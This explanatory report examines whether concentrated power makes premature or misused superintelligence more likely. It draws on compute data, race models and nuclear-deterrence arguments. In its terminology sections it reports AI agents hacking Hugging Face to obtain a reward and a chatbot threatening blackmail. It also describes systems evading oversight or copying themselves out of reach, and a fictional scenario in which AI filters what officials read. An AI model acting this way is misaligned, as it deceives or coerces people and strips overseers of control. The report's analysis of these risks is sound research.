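# Does concentrated power make dangerous superintelligence more likely to be built and misused?

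## The question and its parts

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive work. Many people who worry about it also worry about who will build it. They claim, roughly, that when a few states or firms hold most of the world's power, they become more likely to build superintelligence before anyone can make it safe, and more likely to turn it against other people once they have it. This claim is causal, so it could be false even if the strongest states and firms do build superintelligence. They might build it for reasons unrelated to their strength, or build it more carefully than weaker actors would in their place.

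Superintelligence is, for now, a theoretical possibility. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have quickly moved to earlier dates since then, and many people now expect such systems within a decade.

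### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the lower threshold, is AI that does virtually all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. An AGI could do the job of a tax lawyer, a chemist or a programmer. In Rendall and colleagues' comparison, a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because an AGI could also do AI research and help design its successors. People in the field call the resulting runaway progress an intelligence explosion and disagree about whether it would happen.

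Writers define "AGI" and "superintelligence" differently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) counts a system as AGI if it outperforms 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) reserves the term for systems much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work, which others would already call superintelligence. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* reports that the order binds only the executive branch and leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged. A federal web page about "super intelligence" may therefore describe an ordinary chatbot.

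Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, gives a simple example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, and nobody could have told this from its behaviour in training. Rendall and colleagues describe a more serious case from 2026, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They count it as evidence that present systems knowingly break rules to obtain a reward.

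Loss of control is a further step, at which people can no longer correct or stop the system. The safety report also describes an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user. That chatbot was misaligned, but its maker could still retrain it or switch it off, which would not be possible with a system that had copied itself onto servers its makers could not reach. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system gets round human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or because competition presses them to. For example, an army might let AI run its logistics, then its targeting, because the enemy does the same, until it has no officers left who could take the work back.

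Misuse occurs when a system obeys the people who direct it and they use it to harm or dominate others. For example, a security minister might tell it to identify every opposition organiser and have them arrested. A system can be misused even if it is "aligned" in the technical sense, which means only that it tries to do what its designers or users want, whoever they are. Rendall and colleagues expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's.

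The last term, decisive strategic advantage, means a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A state would have one if its AI could find and destroy every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher before they fired, though analysts disagree about whether any AI could do that.

### Where power gathers

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. Power is concentrated when few actors hold most of that ability, but calling it concentrated means little unless one specifies the group of actors being considered.

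Between states, concentration means that one or two countries can get their way against the rest through wealth, armed force or control of the hardware AI runs on. Between firms, it means that a handful of companies own the leading systems and the data centres. Inside a single government or company, it means that a few people at the top can act without the consent of those below them. This last kind is the easiest to overlook, because an organisation looks like one actor from outside. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who might turn on them. Heads of companies have likewise needed boards and senior executives. Loyal AI systems could do much of that work instead. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build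 the atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A project that size needs a large workforce that finds the work at least acceptable. With enough AI workers, a small group would not need to persuade so many people. The literature on AI-enabled coups, in which a few people seize power by relying on AI in place of human supporters, starts from this possibility.

One kind of concentration can change without the others. If the United States merged its AI companies into one project, concentration among American firms would rise sharply, while the balance between the United States and China might hardly change. Concentration inside the merged project would depend on who sat on its board and who could overrule the board.

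One kind of concentration can also turn into another. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, an American company named Apex AI automates AI research in 2029 and pulls ahead of its competitors. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it puts all American AI development under a council of officials and laboratory executives, and Apex takes three of the nine seats. By 2035 a few executives are steering the council, because their AI systems draft most of its proposals and filter what the other members read. The story is deliberately stylised and isn't evidence of how likely this outcome is, but it shows why a policy aimed at concentration between states, such as getting ahead of China, could end in concentration inside one organisation.

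### Power, lead and number of rivals

A second ambiguity is that "concentrated" can refer to how much power an actor has, how far it leads, or how few rivals it faces. An actor can rank high on one of these and low on another. Two superpowers with evenly matched AI programmes each have enormous power and only one serious rival, but neither has a lead. A start-up that finds a better training method may be months ahead of ten competitors while having little money and no military power.

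Even careful work blends a state's power with its lead in the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the competition for superintelligence as a game between two states, each of which decides whether to race or pause. One variable is the capability gap, which is how far the leader, the actor closest to superintelligence, is ahead of the laggard. They calculate the gap from factors such as computing power, research progress and GDP. But GDP measures a state's power at least as much as its lead, so a rich state that started late and a poorer one that started early could get the same score. They also include only one rival to the leader, on the grounds that computing infrastructure and talent are already so concentrated. That seems a fair simplification for the United States and China, but it means the model can't be used to predict what a third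 competitor would change.

The separation matters because the quantities affect different dangers. In this literature, a race is a competition in which actors give up safety for speed. How hard an actor races presumably depends on its lead and on the number of rivals close behind. How much it could harm other people with a finished system depends more on its total power and on whether anyone could still resist. Someone who calls concentration safe often has a long lead or few racers in mind, while someone who calls it dangerous often means great power in few hands, so they can seem to disagree without disputing any fact.

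### Cause and prize

Concentrated power can be a cause of superintelligence, because only actors who are already powerful have the resources to build it. It can also be a result, because whoever builds superintelligence becomes powerful. This report asks about concentrated power as a cause, but the prospect of gaining power is much of the motive for building superintelligence.

The size of the prize depends on the winner's advantage, which is how much better it is to come first than second. Roussel and colleagues vary it from 0, where coming first brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Trump appears to put it near 1. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, he told a White House audience, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place. He had renamed all AI "super intelligence" that same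 day, so he may not have meant superintelligence in the narrower sense.

Concentrated power could help an actor build superintelligence, which could then concentrate power further. An actor with more money and chips trains better systems. Those systems earn revenue, attract investment and take over part of the research that produces the next generation, which gives the actor still more money and chips and a longer lead. Stead and Hobbs describe a slow version, in which a country or laboratory gains ground gradually and its lead then reinforces itself, and a sudden version that runs through an intelligence explosion. If enough governments believe that superintelligence would bring them power, they will spend on building it first, and their spending will concentrate chips and talent even if the belief is wrong or superintelligence is never built.

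Every step in that loop can fail. The intelligence explosion might fizzle and let laggards catch up, as 80,000 Hours concedes, or commercial competition might keep strong systems in many hands. Still, the possibility of a loop complicates the evidence, because finding that the most powerful states and firms have the most advanced AI does not show whether the power or the AI came first.

### The danger as a sum

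Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung set out a dilemma that suggests how to divide the problem. If people build a very capable system that is misaligned, it may take control from them. If they build one that is aligned, whoever directs it may misuse it. Misuse requires control, since nobody can carry out a plan of conquest with a system that does not follow instructions. The two disasters therefore lie on separate branches, and their chances add up:

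$$D = P(E)\times P(L \mid E) + P(K)\times P(M \mid K)$$

Here $D$ is the danger, $L$ is loss of control, and $M$ is misuse. $E$ is the event that someone builds superintelligence before it is safe, meaning before its makers can reliably keep it under control. $K$ is the event that someone builds superintelligence and it stays under control, whether through care or luck. The vertical bar means "given that".

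This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms interact. It assumes that somebody will certainly build superintelligence and that several rivals are close together. The chance of building it too early is 80%, and the chance of losing control in that case is 25%, so the first term is 20%. Control survives in the other 80% of cases. If misuse follows in a tenth of those, the second term is 8% and the danger is 28%.

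Suppose instead that one actor pulls far ahead and takes its time, so that the chance of building too early falls to 40%. The first term halves to 10%, and control survives in 90% of cases. But no one can resist the leader, so suppose the chance of misuse rises from 10% to 30%. The second term becomes 27%, and the total danger is 37%, which is higher than before even though loss of control is half as likely. If the chance of misuse had risen only to 15%, the total would have fallen to 23.5%. The break-even point is 20%. Other invented numbers could reverse the result again, so finding out whether concentrated power raises or lowers the total danger requires examining each term separately.

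The terms are also not independent. If somebody is certain to build superintelligence, and $x$ is the overall chance of losing control while $m$ is the chance of misuse given control, the sum simplifies to

$$D = m + x(1-m).$$

Cutting $x$ by ten percentage points lowers the danger by less than ten points, and by very little if misuse is nearly certain, because somebody can misuse any superintelligence that people manage to control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of misuse, although they think a technique could in principle avoid this.

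The sum helps sort arguments but has limits as a measurement. It counts a dictatorship and human extinction as equally bad, so a reader who thinks one is far worse would need to weight the terms. It also leaves out wars over who builds the system first. The branches can overlap, since a person could instruct an AI to escape control, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) mentions misuse that causes misalignment by corrupting training. For similar reasons, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* against reducing every pathway to one universal equation.

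80,000 Hours, like Stead and Hobbs, holds that concentration is the danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse want institutions set up now to keep the most advanced AI accessible to many parties, both within and across countries. The case for concentration as a protection draws on models such as that of Roussel and colleagues. They argue for a moratorium on superintelligence, not for concentration, but in their game a clear leader is far enough ahead to pause, while near-equals are the most tempted to cut corners. The game has no separate term for misuse. A state scores zero if its rival wins everything, but a loss of control can harm it by more than victory would have been worth.

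## Who has the means to build it

Nobody knows what it would take to build superintelligence. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, requires enormous numbers of specialised chips, and many forecasts assume that superintelligence will come from the same process on a larger scale. If they are right, wealth or political influence helps an actor build superintelligence only to the extent that the actor can turn it into chips, electricity and people who know how to use them.

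### How power becomes computing capacity

A developer trains a model by running calculations over a large body of data, and more computing capacity, or "compute", generally yields a better model. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Chip performance per dollar has risen only about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. An actor that wants to stay at the frontier must therefore spend far more each year, which rules out nearly everyone.

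Much of that money goes to a single chip designer. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a research note from the bank MUFG, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at over 80%. TSMC, a contract manufacturer, makes Nvidia's chips mostly in Taiwan, and it also makes the AI chips that Google, Amazon and AMD design. The American lead therefore depends on factories in Taiwan, which China claims, and a blockade would hurt even the richest buyers.

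Chips also need electricity and a building to house them. As of November 2026, the largest AI data centre can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Amazon runs it for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

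Building on this scale requires dealing with governments. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* reports that opponents in Utah have held up Stratos, a project that at full size would use more electricity than the entire state. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has moved faster at its Colossus 2 site on the border of Tennessee and Mississippi. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* reports that Mississippi's environmental regulator accused the company of starting earthworks before its permit covered them and sought about $6.1 million in fines. That is less than 1% of the $659 million price of one additional building there. The civil rights organisation NAACP also sued over a gas power station that, it alleges, the company built and ran without permits. A court refused the US Justice Department's request to block the suit, but the request suggests that a government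 can support a project in ways beyond granting permits.

States also control where chips may go. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain computing power that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Finished models are harder to control than chips because they are files of numbers. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects the leading companies to need state protection against thieves, who could steal a model without moving any hardware.

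AI developers with plenty of chips can attract researchers whom salaries alone would not. Researchers can't be sure a new training method works until someone has tried it at scale, so those who join an employer with little compute give up much of what they need to do their job.

### The inputs in late 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that at the end of October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected their capital spending for the year to reach $720–740 billion. Amazon accounts for $220 billion of that. The four spent $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Some of this spending is not for AI, but most of the increase is for chips and data centres.

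Even these companies can no longer pay for all of it from their own earnings. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that three of the four had negative cash flow in the third quarter, that Google's parent Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares, and that the four lost $900 billion in market value after reporting their results. To keep building, they now depend partly on outside investors, who could stop funding them.

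A few companies also own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the same four companies and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. MUFG puts the United States' share of frontier compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at less than 5%. Chinese companies can use more compute than China's share suggests, because American export rules stop sales of the most advanced chips but not remote access to them, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* points out.

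The gap in spending between the two countries is about as wide. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five American companies will spend $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for China's four largest. Dollar figures can mislead, though, because building may cost less in China. *China built an AI campus's first phase* (Linford, 2026) cites a report that a campus in Inner Mongolia completed its first 120 megawatts within a year at about a fifth of the American cost. China's difficulty is with the chips that go inside the buildings. The table compares two American sites with the one described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), counting compute in units of Nvidia's older H100 chip. The compute figures for the American sites come from Epoch AI, as reported by Kiplinger.

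| Site | Power (MW) | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Compute per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, United States | 1,037 | 818,000 | about 790 |
| Colossus 2, United States | 946 | 1,100,000 | about 1,160 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 | 81,000 | about 480 |

These are estimates, and the power figures could easily be off by a factor of 1.4, but a megawatt at either American site appears to support considerably more computing. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, lacks the fast memory they need and the newest manufacturing processes. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei will produce about a hundredth as much computing power as Nvidia.

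The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build the most advanced models. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together had fewer than 4 million of the world's roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, partly from companies that compete with them. The owners could stop renting to them, so the power to build advanced models is somewhat more divided than a ranking of data centres suggests.

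### How quickly the followers arrive

Other builders follow the richest ones closely, so compute does not decide everything. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it up, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it.

The developers of strong open-weight models, such as the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, are themselves well funded, so free models spread the ability to use advanced AI much further than the ability to build it. An average lag can also hide larger gaps in particular skills. Heffernan mentions a joint American and British assessment that found Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than the newest American models at cyber tasks.

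Followers can catch up partly because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research estimating that the compute needed falls by about a factor of three a year. If a training run costs $1 billion today, someone could match the result for about $37 million in three years, even if chips became no cheaper. They also cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and the use of software tools, add another factor of three a year. Together, these gains would cut the cost to about $1.4 million. That probably overstates how much poor builders would benefit, since many of the later improvements use more compute whenever someone runs the model. DeepSeek-V3, a famous example of cheap training, supposedly cost $5.58 million to train. Carvalho thinks this was probably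 less than a tenth of what American companies had spent on comparable models.

A rough formula shows how much time an advantage in compute buys. Suppose that the leader has $r$ times as much compute as the follower, that both know the same methods, and that the "effective compute" of each, meaning raw compute multiplied by efficiency, grows by a factor $g$ every year. The follower then reaches the leader's present position after

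$$\tau = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}$$

years. With growth of 4.5 times a year in compute and 3 times in efficiency, $g$ is 13.5. A 16-fold advantage then gives a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, arrived at the same 13 months for a 16-fold American advantage over China by analysing model performance, according to Heffernan. The agreement is encouraging but shouldn't inspire much confidence. The recent growth rate of training compute is so uncertain that the formula would also allow anything from about 9 to 22 months.

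The lead time grows with the logarithm of the leader's advantage, and this matters more than the exact number. Doubling the advantage from 16-fold to 32-fold adds only about three months. More spending extends the lead, but each extra month costs more than the last, and a leader who stops investing soon loses the lead.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the actual American lead over China is even shorter, about six and a half months. It attributes much of the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. Distillation removes roughly half of the lead that compute alone would give, but it works only on models that outsiders can query.

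All of this assumes that progress continues at roughly its present speed. If AI takes over the research and progress becomes ten times faster, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario of a century's technological development in a decade, four months would contain more than three years of progress at today's rate. A follower only four months behind might then face a wholly different kind of system.

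The follower might also take longer to catch up. Knowledge now spreads through published papers, people who change jobs and models that anyone can query. A company whose AI systems do its research could keep its results secret, have few employees for rivals to hire and release nothing until it had finished. Efficiency gains would also favour the leader for a while, because it would have the most chips to run automated researchers on. But this argument holds only if progress is both automated and fast. If the decisive experiments take months to run, or if further progress has to wait for new chip factories, followers get time to catch up.

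### From a temporary lead to a lasting one

An early lead could also last for economic reasons. Growth rates that differ only modestly can change the order of nations: MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if the American economy had grown half as fast from 1950 to 2020, it would have ended up about the size of Germany's. They then consider growth that itself speeds up. In their toy model, the size of an economy at time $t$ is $E(t)=e^{t^n}$, and the leader is further along the same curve by an amount $c$. The leader's economy is then larger by the factor

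$$R(t)=e^{(t+c)^n-t^n}.$$

When $n$ is 1, growth is exponential and this factor stays constant. When $n$ is greater than 1, it rises without limit. With $n=2$ and $c=1$, the leader's economy is about 20 times larger than the follower's at $t=1$ and about 150 times larger at $t=2$. As growth accelerates, the same head start gives the leader a larger relative advantage, even if the leader does nothing to hold the follower back.

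This result depends heavily on the head start staying fixed. If the follower used copied technology to cut its delay from 1 to 0.5 between those two dates, the leader's economy would be only about 16 times larger than the follower's at the second date, so the gap would have narrowed. The toy model therefore supports a lasting lead only if growth keeps accelerating for long enough and the follower cannot learn much faster than the leader did.

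MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a more deliberate route. A leader could use its temporary wealth to buy rare minerals, chip materials and sites for power stations before others saw their value, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or build solar farms on the high seas and in space. This route depends less on the growth curve, but owners would have to sell too cheaply, and governments would have to keep honouring the leader's claims after understanding what was happening.

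Carvalho describes how such a lead could grow within an economy with the state's help. Governments that fear China and badly need growth finance AI companies, exempt them from rules on land, energy and data, and perhaps limit their number. Cheap capital and light regulation then let these companies buy up their suppliers and customers, in what he calls an "AI black hole". They can also raise prices for the firms that remain independent, since an accountancy firm that has dismissed most of its staff and reorganised around one AI system cannot easily refuse to pay more. Abroad, the United States could withdraw AI workers from a country that displeased it, much as a union withdraws labour in a strike.

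Carvalho presents this as a worst case. His main assumption is that the leading companies have a "moat", meaning that advanced AI continues to require vast capital and secret knowledge. Without a moat, he thinks profits could move to companies that sell useful applications, as they did on the internet, where Google and Amazon did better than the makers of network equipment. Power could still concentrate in those companies, though probably less. A government could also create a moat by restricting the strongest AI on grounds of national security.

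The evidence from 2026 fits neither of his scenarios neatly. The largest owners' rising share of compute looks like a barrier to competitors. But a supplier that tried to take most of its customers' profits would have to compete with models about four months older that anyone could download. The accountancy firm would probably accept the older model, unless four months of progress had come to make an enormous difference in ability. Both routes to a lasting lead therefore depend heavily on how fast progress becomes.

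### One builder or several

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how concentration affects when someone builds superintelligence. Spreading the chips widely would delay it. If sixteen builders each had a sixteenth of a single project's compute, each would be about 13 months behind that project. Going from today's few builders to one would bring the date forward by less. A project that took over all of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have had a little over four times as much as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, enough to put it six or seven months ahead. It might gain more time by ending duplicate experiments and sharing secrets, or lose time in the merger.

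However, the formula takes the growth rate as given, and rivalry may be part of the reason growth is so fast. Spending by the four largest companies more than tripled in two years while they competed for the same customers. Their faith in the technology could also explain the increase, and Carvalho cites economists who find that competition can discourage investment by eroding profits. But suppose a merged project started with a fourfold advantage in effective compute and then, without rivals, its growth slowed from 13.5 times a year to 8. If superintelligence needed 100 times today's effective compute, the merged project would reach it in about 19 months and the competitors in 21. If it needed a million times as much, the merged project would take about six years and the competitors five years and four months.

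Pooling chips in a single project therefore looks faster if superintelligence is near, while competition among a few rich builders looks faster if it is far away. Either would probably produce superintelligence sooner than dividing the same chips evenly among many small builders. On capacity alone, concentration makes superintelligence arrive sooner, mostly because it creates a few very large builders. Merging those builders into one could bring the date forward or push it back by some months.

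## What states hope to gain from superintelligence

A state with enough chips to build superintelligence could use them to design medicines instead, and wait until someone knew how to control anything stronger. To show that powerful states are dangerous builders, one also has to show that they want superintelligence badly enough to build it early. Rendall and colleagues give a short argument that they do, which runs roughly as follows:

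1. States and their leaders will demand AI that serves their own interests, not humanity's.
2. States that want more international influence will therefore be behind the most powerful systems.
3. Those that do not put power first will lose influence to those that do.

If all this is right, the most capable AI will serve whoever wants power most. Rendall and colleagues think this could lead to catastrophe even if the AI is aligned.

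Governments surely want AI that serves their own interests, just as defence ministries buy missiles to serve their own countries rather than humanity. But self-interest can also favour caution, because no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

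A government may also believe that its own victory would be good for everyone. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes the self-interested case for racing from a moral one, in which a liberal democracy should win because it is less likely to abuse its power. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. A state that believed this would race just as hard as a selfish one, though it might behave differently after winning.

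The argument is weaker when it moves from governments wanting loyal AI to governments being behind the most powerful AI. Private companies built the leading systems of 2026, largely for paying customers. But governments could take over such systems or direct their use, and they probably would if they thought their survival depended on it. So this part of the argument also depends on how much governments think they could gain from the most powerful AI.

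### Whether selection needs many rivals

Rendall and colleagues cite Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) for the claim that power-seekers win out. Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet these conditions without genes, because they differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and customers adopt whichever work best. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options, so it will tend to do better and others will copy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the three conditions and warns that amoral competition can favour traits that people consider immoral.

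Hendrycks is writing about AI systems, and it is not obvious that his argument carries over to states. States do differ, and governments imitate successful rivals. But states rarely die out, and very few of them can build advanced AI. A simple model shows what selection among them would require. Let $p$ be the share of world influence held by states that put power first, and let their influence grow faster than that of other states by a rate $s$. Then

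$$\frac{dp}{dt}=s\,p(1-p).$$

If power-first states start with 10% of world influence and $s$ is 10% a year, they need about 22 years to reach half. If superintelligence raised $s$ to 100% a year, they would need just over two years. Selection among states is therefore slow unless AI gives power-first states a very large advantage.

The model applies even with only two states, provided they differ. Having more states mainly raises the chance that at least one puts power first. If each has an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 36% with two states and 89% with ten. With a single state, the chance is 20%, and there can be no selection between states. Hendrycks describes a similar optimistic scenario in which one laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it cheaply enough to discourage competitors, and its trustworthy researchers then shape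 nearly all such AI. He considers this scenario highly improbable, but accepts that selection depends on competition and that global coordination could prevent it.

Concentration of power among states therefore weakens the selection argument, but the remaining states could still be dangerous. Today's great powers may have become great by putting power first, in which case 20% is too low for them. A single dominant state could also run many AI systems and have many agencies competing for influence, so selection could continue inside it.

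### Whether a secure state would gamble

States might seek power even without selection. Offensive realism, a theory of international relations, holds that states try to gain as much power as they can because no world government protects them and they can't be sure of one another's intentions. Maurizio Tinnirello applied the theory to AI in a 2019 chapter. Rendall and colleagues cite him when they suggest that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace the current anarchy among states with a hierarchy. This would give even a very strong state a reason to want superintelligence, because a state at the top of a hierarchy need not fear the others.

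Defensive realists think states mainly want survival and security, which would give a state that is already secure less reason to gamble. Suppose a government values total ruin at 0 and world domination at 1, and an early attempt at superintelligence has an 80% chance of bringing domination and a 20% chance of ruin. The attempt's expected value is then 0.8. A government that values its present position at 0.9 should not make the attempt, while one that values it at 0.5 should.

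But this assumes that a state can keep what it has if it declines to build superintelligence. If its leaders expect a rival to build it and dominate them, declining might be worth only 0.1, and even a very bad gamble looks attractive. Security discourages a state from gambling only while its leaders believe that security will last. In a world with nuclear weapons, that belief depends largely on whether they expect superintelligence to defeat a nuclear deterrent.

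### How superintelligence might decide everything

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take their definition of decisive strategic advantage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Nuclear-armed states are the main obstacle to such an advantage, because they can destroy an attacker's cities even while losing a war. Much of the argument that AI could give a state a decisive advantage is therefore about how AI could take that ability away.

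Nuclear powers keep some weapons on submarines and mobile launchers so that enough of them survive a surprise attack to strike back. A superintelligence might combine satellite images, sonar and intercepted messages well enough to find all of these submarines and launchers at once, and its owner could destroy them before they fired. If a few survived, a much better missile defence might shoot down their missiles. A cyber attack could also disable the systems that carry launch orders, or the weapons themselves.

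Faster research could produce weapons that nobody has thought of yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a century of progress in a decade by imagining the hundred years after 1925 compressed into ten. About 200 days would then separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. A country one year behind would face a nuclear-armed rival before its own scientists had discovered fission. Economic growth could also pay for large numbers of the new weapons.

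### Why a nuclear deterrent might survive

The political scientist James Fearon replies to most of this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that a state with nuclear weapons can devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, even by the United States. Fearon thinks enormous growth from AI would not change this. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

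A successful first strike would require thousands of things to go right. If an attacker has to destroy 100 hidden weapons and has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, it will destroy all of them only 37% of the time. Even if the chance for each weapon is 99.9%, at least one survives in about one attack in ten. Nobody can rehearse such an attack at full scale, so the attacker could not be confident of either figure.

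The defender could also make the search harder. Fearon suggests using many decoys and mentions a proposal to put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where enemy anti-submarine forces could not reach them. A defender could hide weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the attacker's own country. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

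Superintelligence would also struggle to make missile defence reliable, because hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably and an attacker can add decoys until the defender's computers cannot keep up. Even a superintelligence could not predict a route that a general chose by tossing a coin in private. If missile defence did become nearly perfect, nuclear powers could deliver bombs in other ways. Fearon sees no reason why smugglers couldn't bring in small nuclear devices, since they already bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them.

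States could defend against cyber attack by isolating their nuclear systems from outside networks more rigorously and using printed tables of random codes to protect the radio messages they still need. The effects of an attack that only disabled communications would be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Rivals would have time to respond to new inventions, because building and using even a brilliantly designed drone swarm takes factories, trained soldiers and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another.

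The weakest part of this reply is its assumption that defenders have time. Fearon concedes that AI could improve the prospects of a first strike until the other side adapted, although he doubts that leaders would deliberately try one. If AI research took months to do what now takes decades, the defender might still be building its new submarines when the attack came. Fearon also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he considers mind control on that scale fanciful. Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can judge such matters at all, and compare humanity's position to that of gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That doubt applies equally to whether Fearon's countermeasures would work and whether a disarming strike would.

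Fearon's argument also applies directly to relatively few countries, because only nine have nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state that could not conquer any of the other eight might still use AI to dominate many countries without nuclear weapons, unless a nuclear-armed ally was willing to risk war for them. That state would have great scope to misuse superintelligence even without a decisive strategic advantage. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups who might use AI to make biological weapons, a danger that grows as access to the technology spreads.

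### Whether the winner could keep its lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first state to build superintelligence would be far enough ahead to dominate others. People who favour racing seem to assume that AI at some level would overwhelm any AI below it. If progress is more gradual, a state with level 30 AI might easily defeat one with level 15 AI but not one with level 29 AI. To dominate its rivals, a state would need a long lead, but they could catch up more cheaply than it could advance, partly by copying its models.

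Rival states could also steal a finished model and skip the research and training that produced it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, where a developer at the highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. As of 2025, observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes could raise them to four or five.

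Stealing the leader's model would not make the two states equal, however, because the thief would still need chips to run it. On MUFG's estimates of compute, China could run only about a fifth as many copies as the United States. The leader might also have a better model by the time the stolen one was working. Repeated theft would keep the follower close behind but might not let it catch up, and theft would stop working if AI made networks much easier to defend.

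An intelligence explosion might let one state pull ahead faster than its rivals could catch up by spying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage to use. They don't rule out a decisive advantage, but conclude that it is less likely than its advocates suppose. That seems right for the great powers, which have nuclear weapons, spies and many chips of their own. A small country with none of these could not count on catching up.

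### Belief in the prize

Leaders have to decide whether to build superintelligence before anyone can know what it would do for them, so they will act on expectations that may be wrong. Karl Mueller argues, in the same collection as Fearon's chapter, that a state that fears a disarming strike might take preventive action even if such a strike is technically impossible. If a government sees even a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence would let a rival rule over it, that may be enough to justify a very expensive programme.

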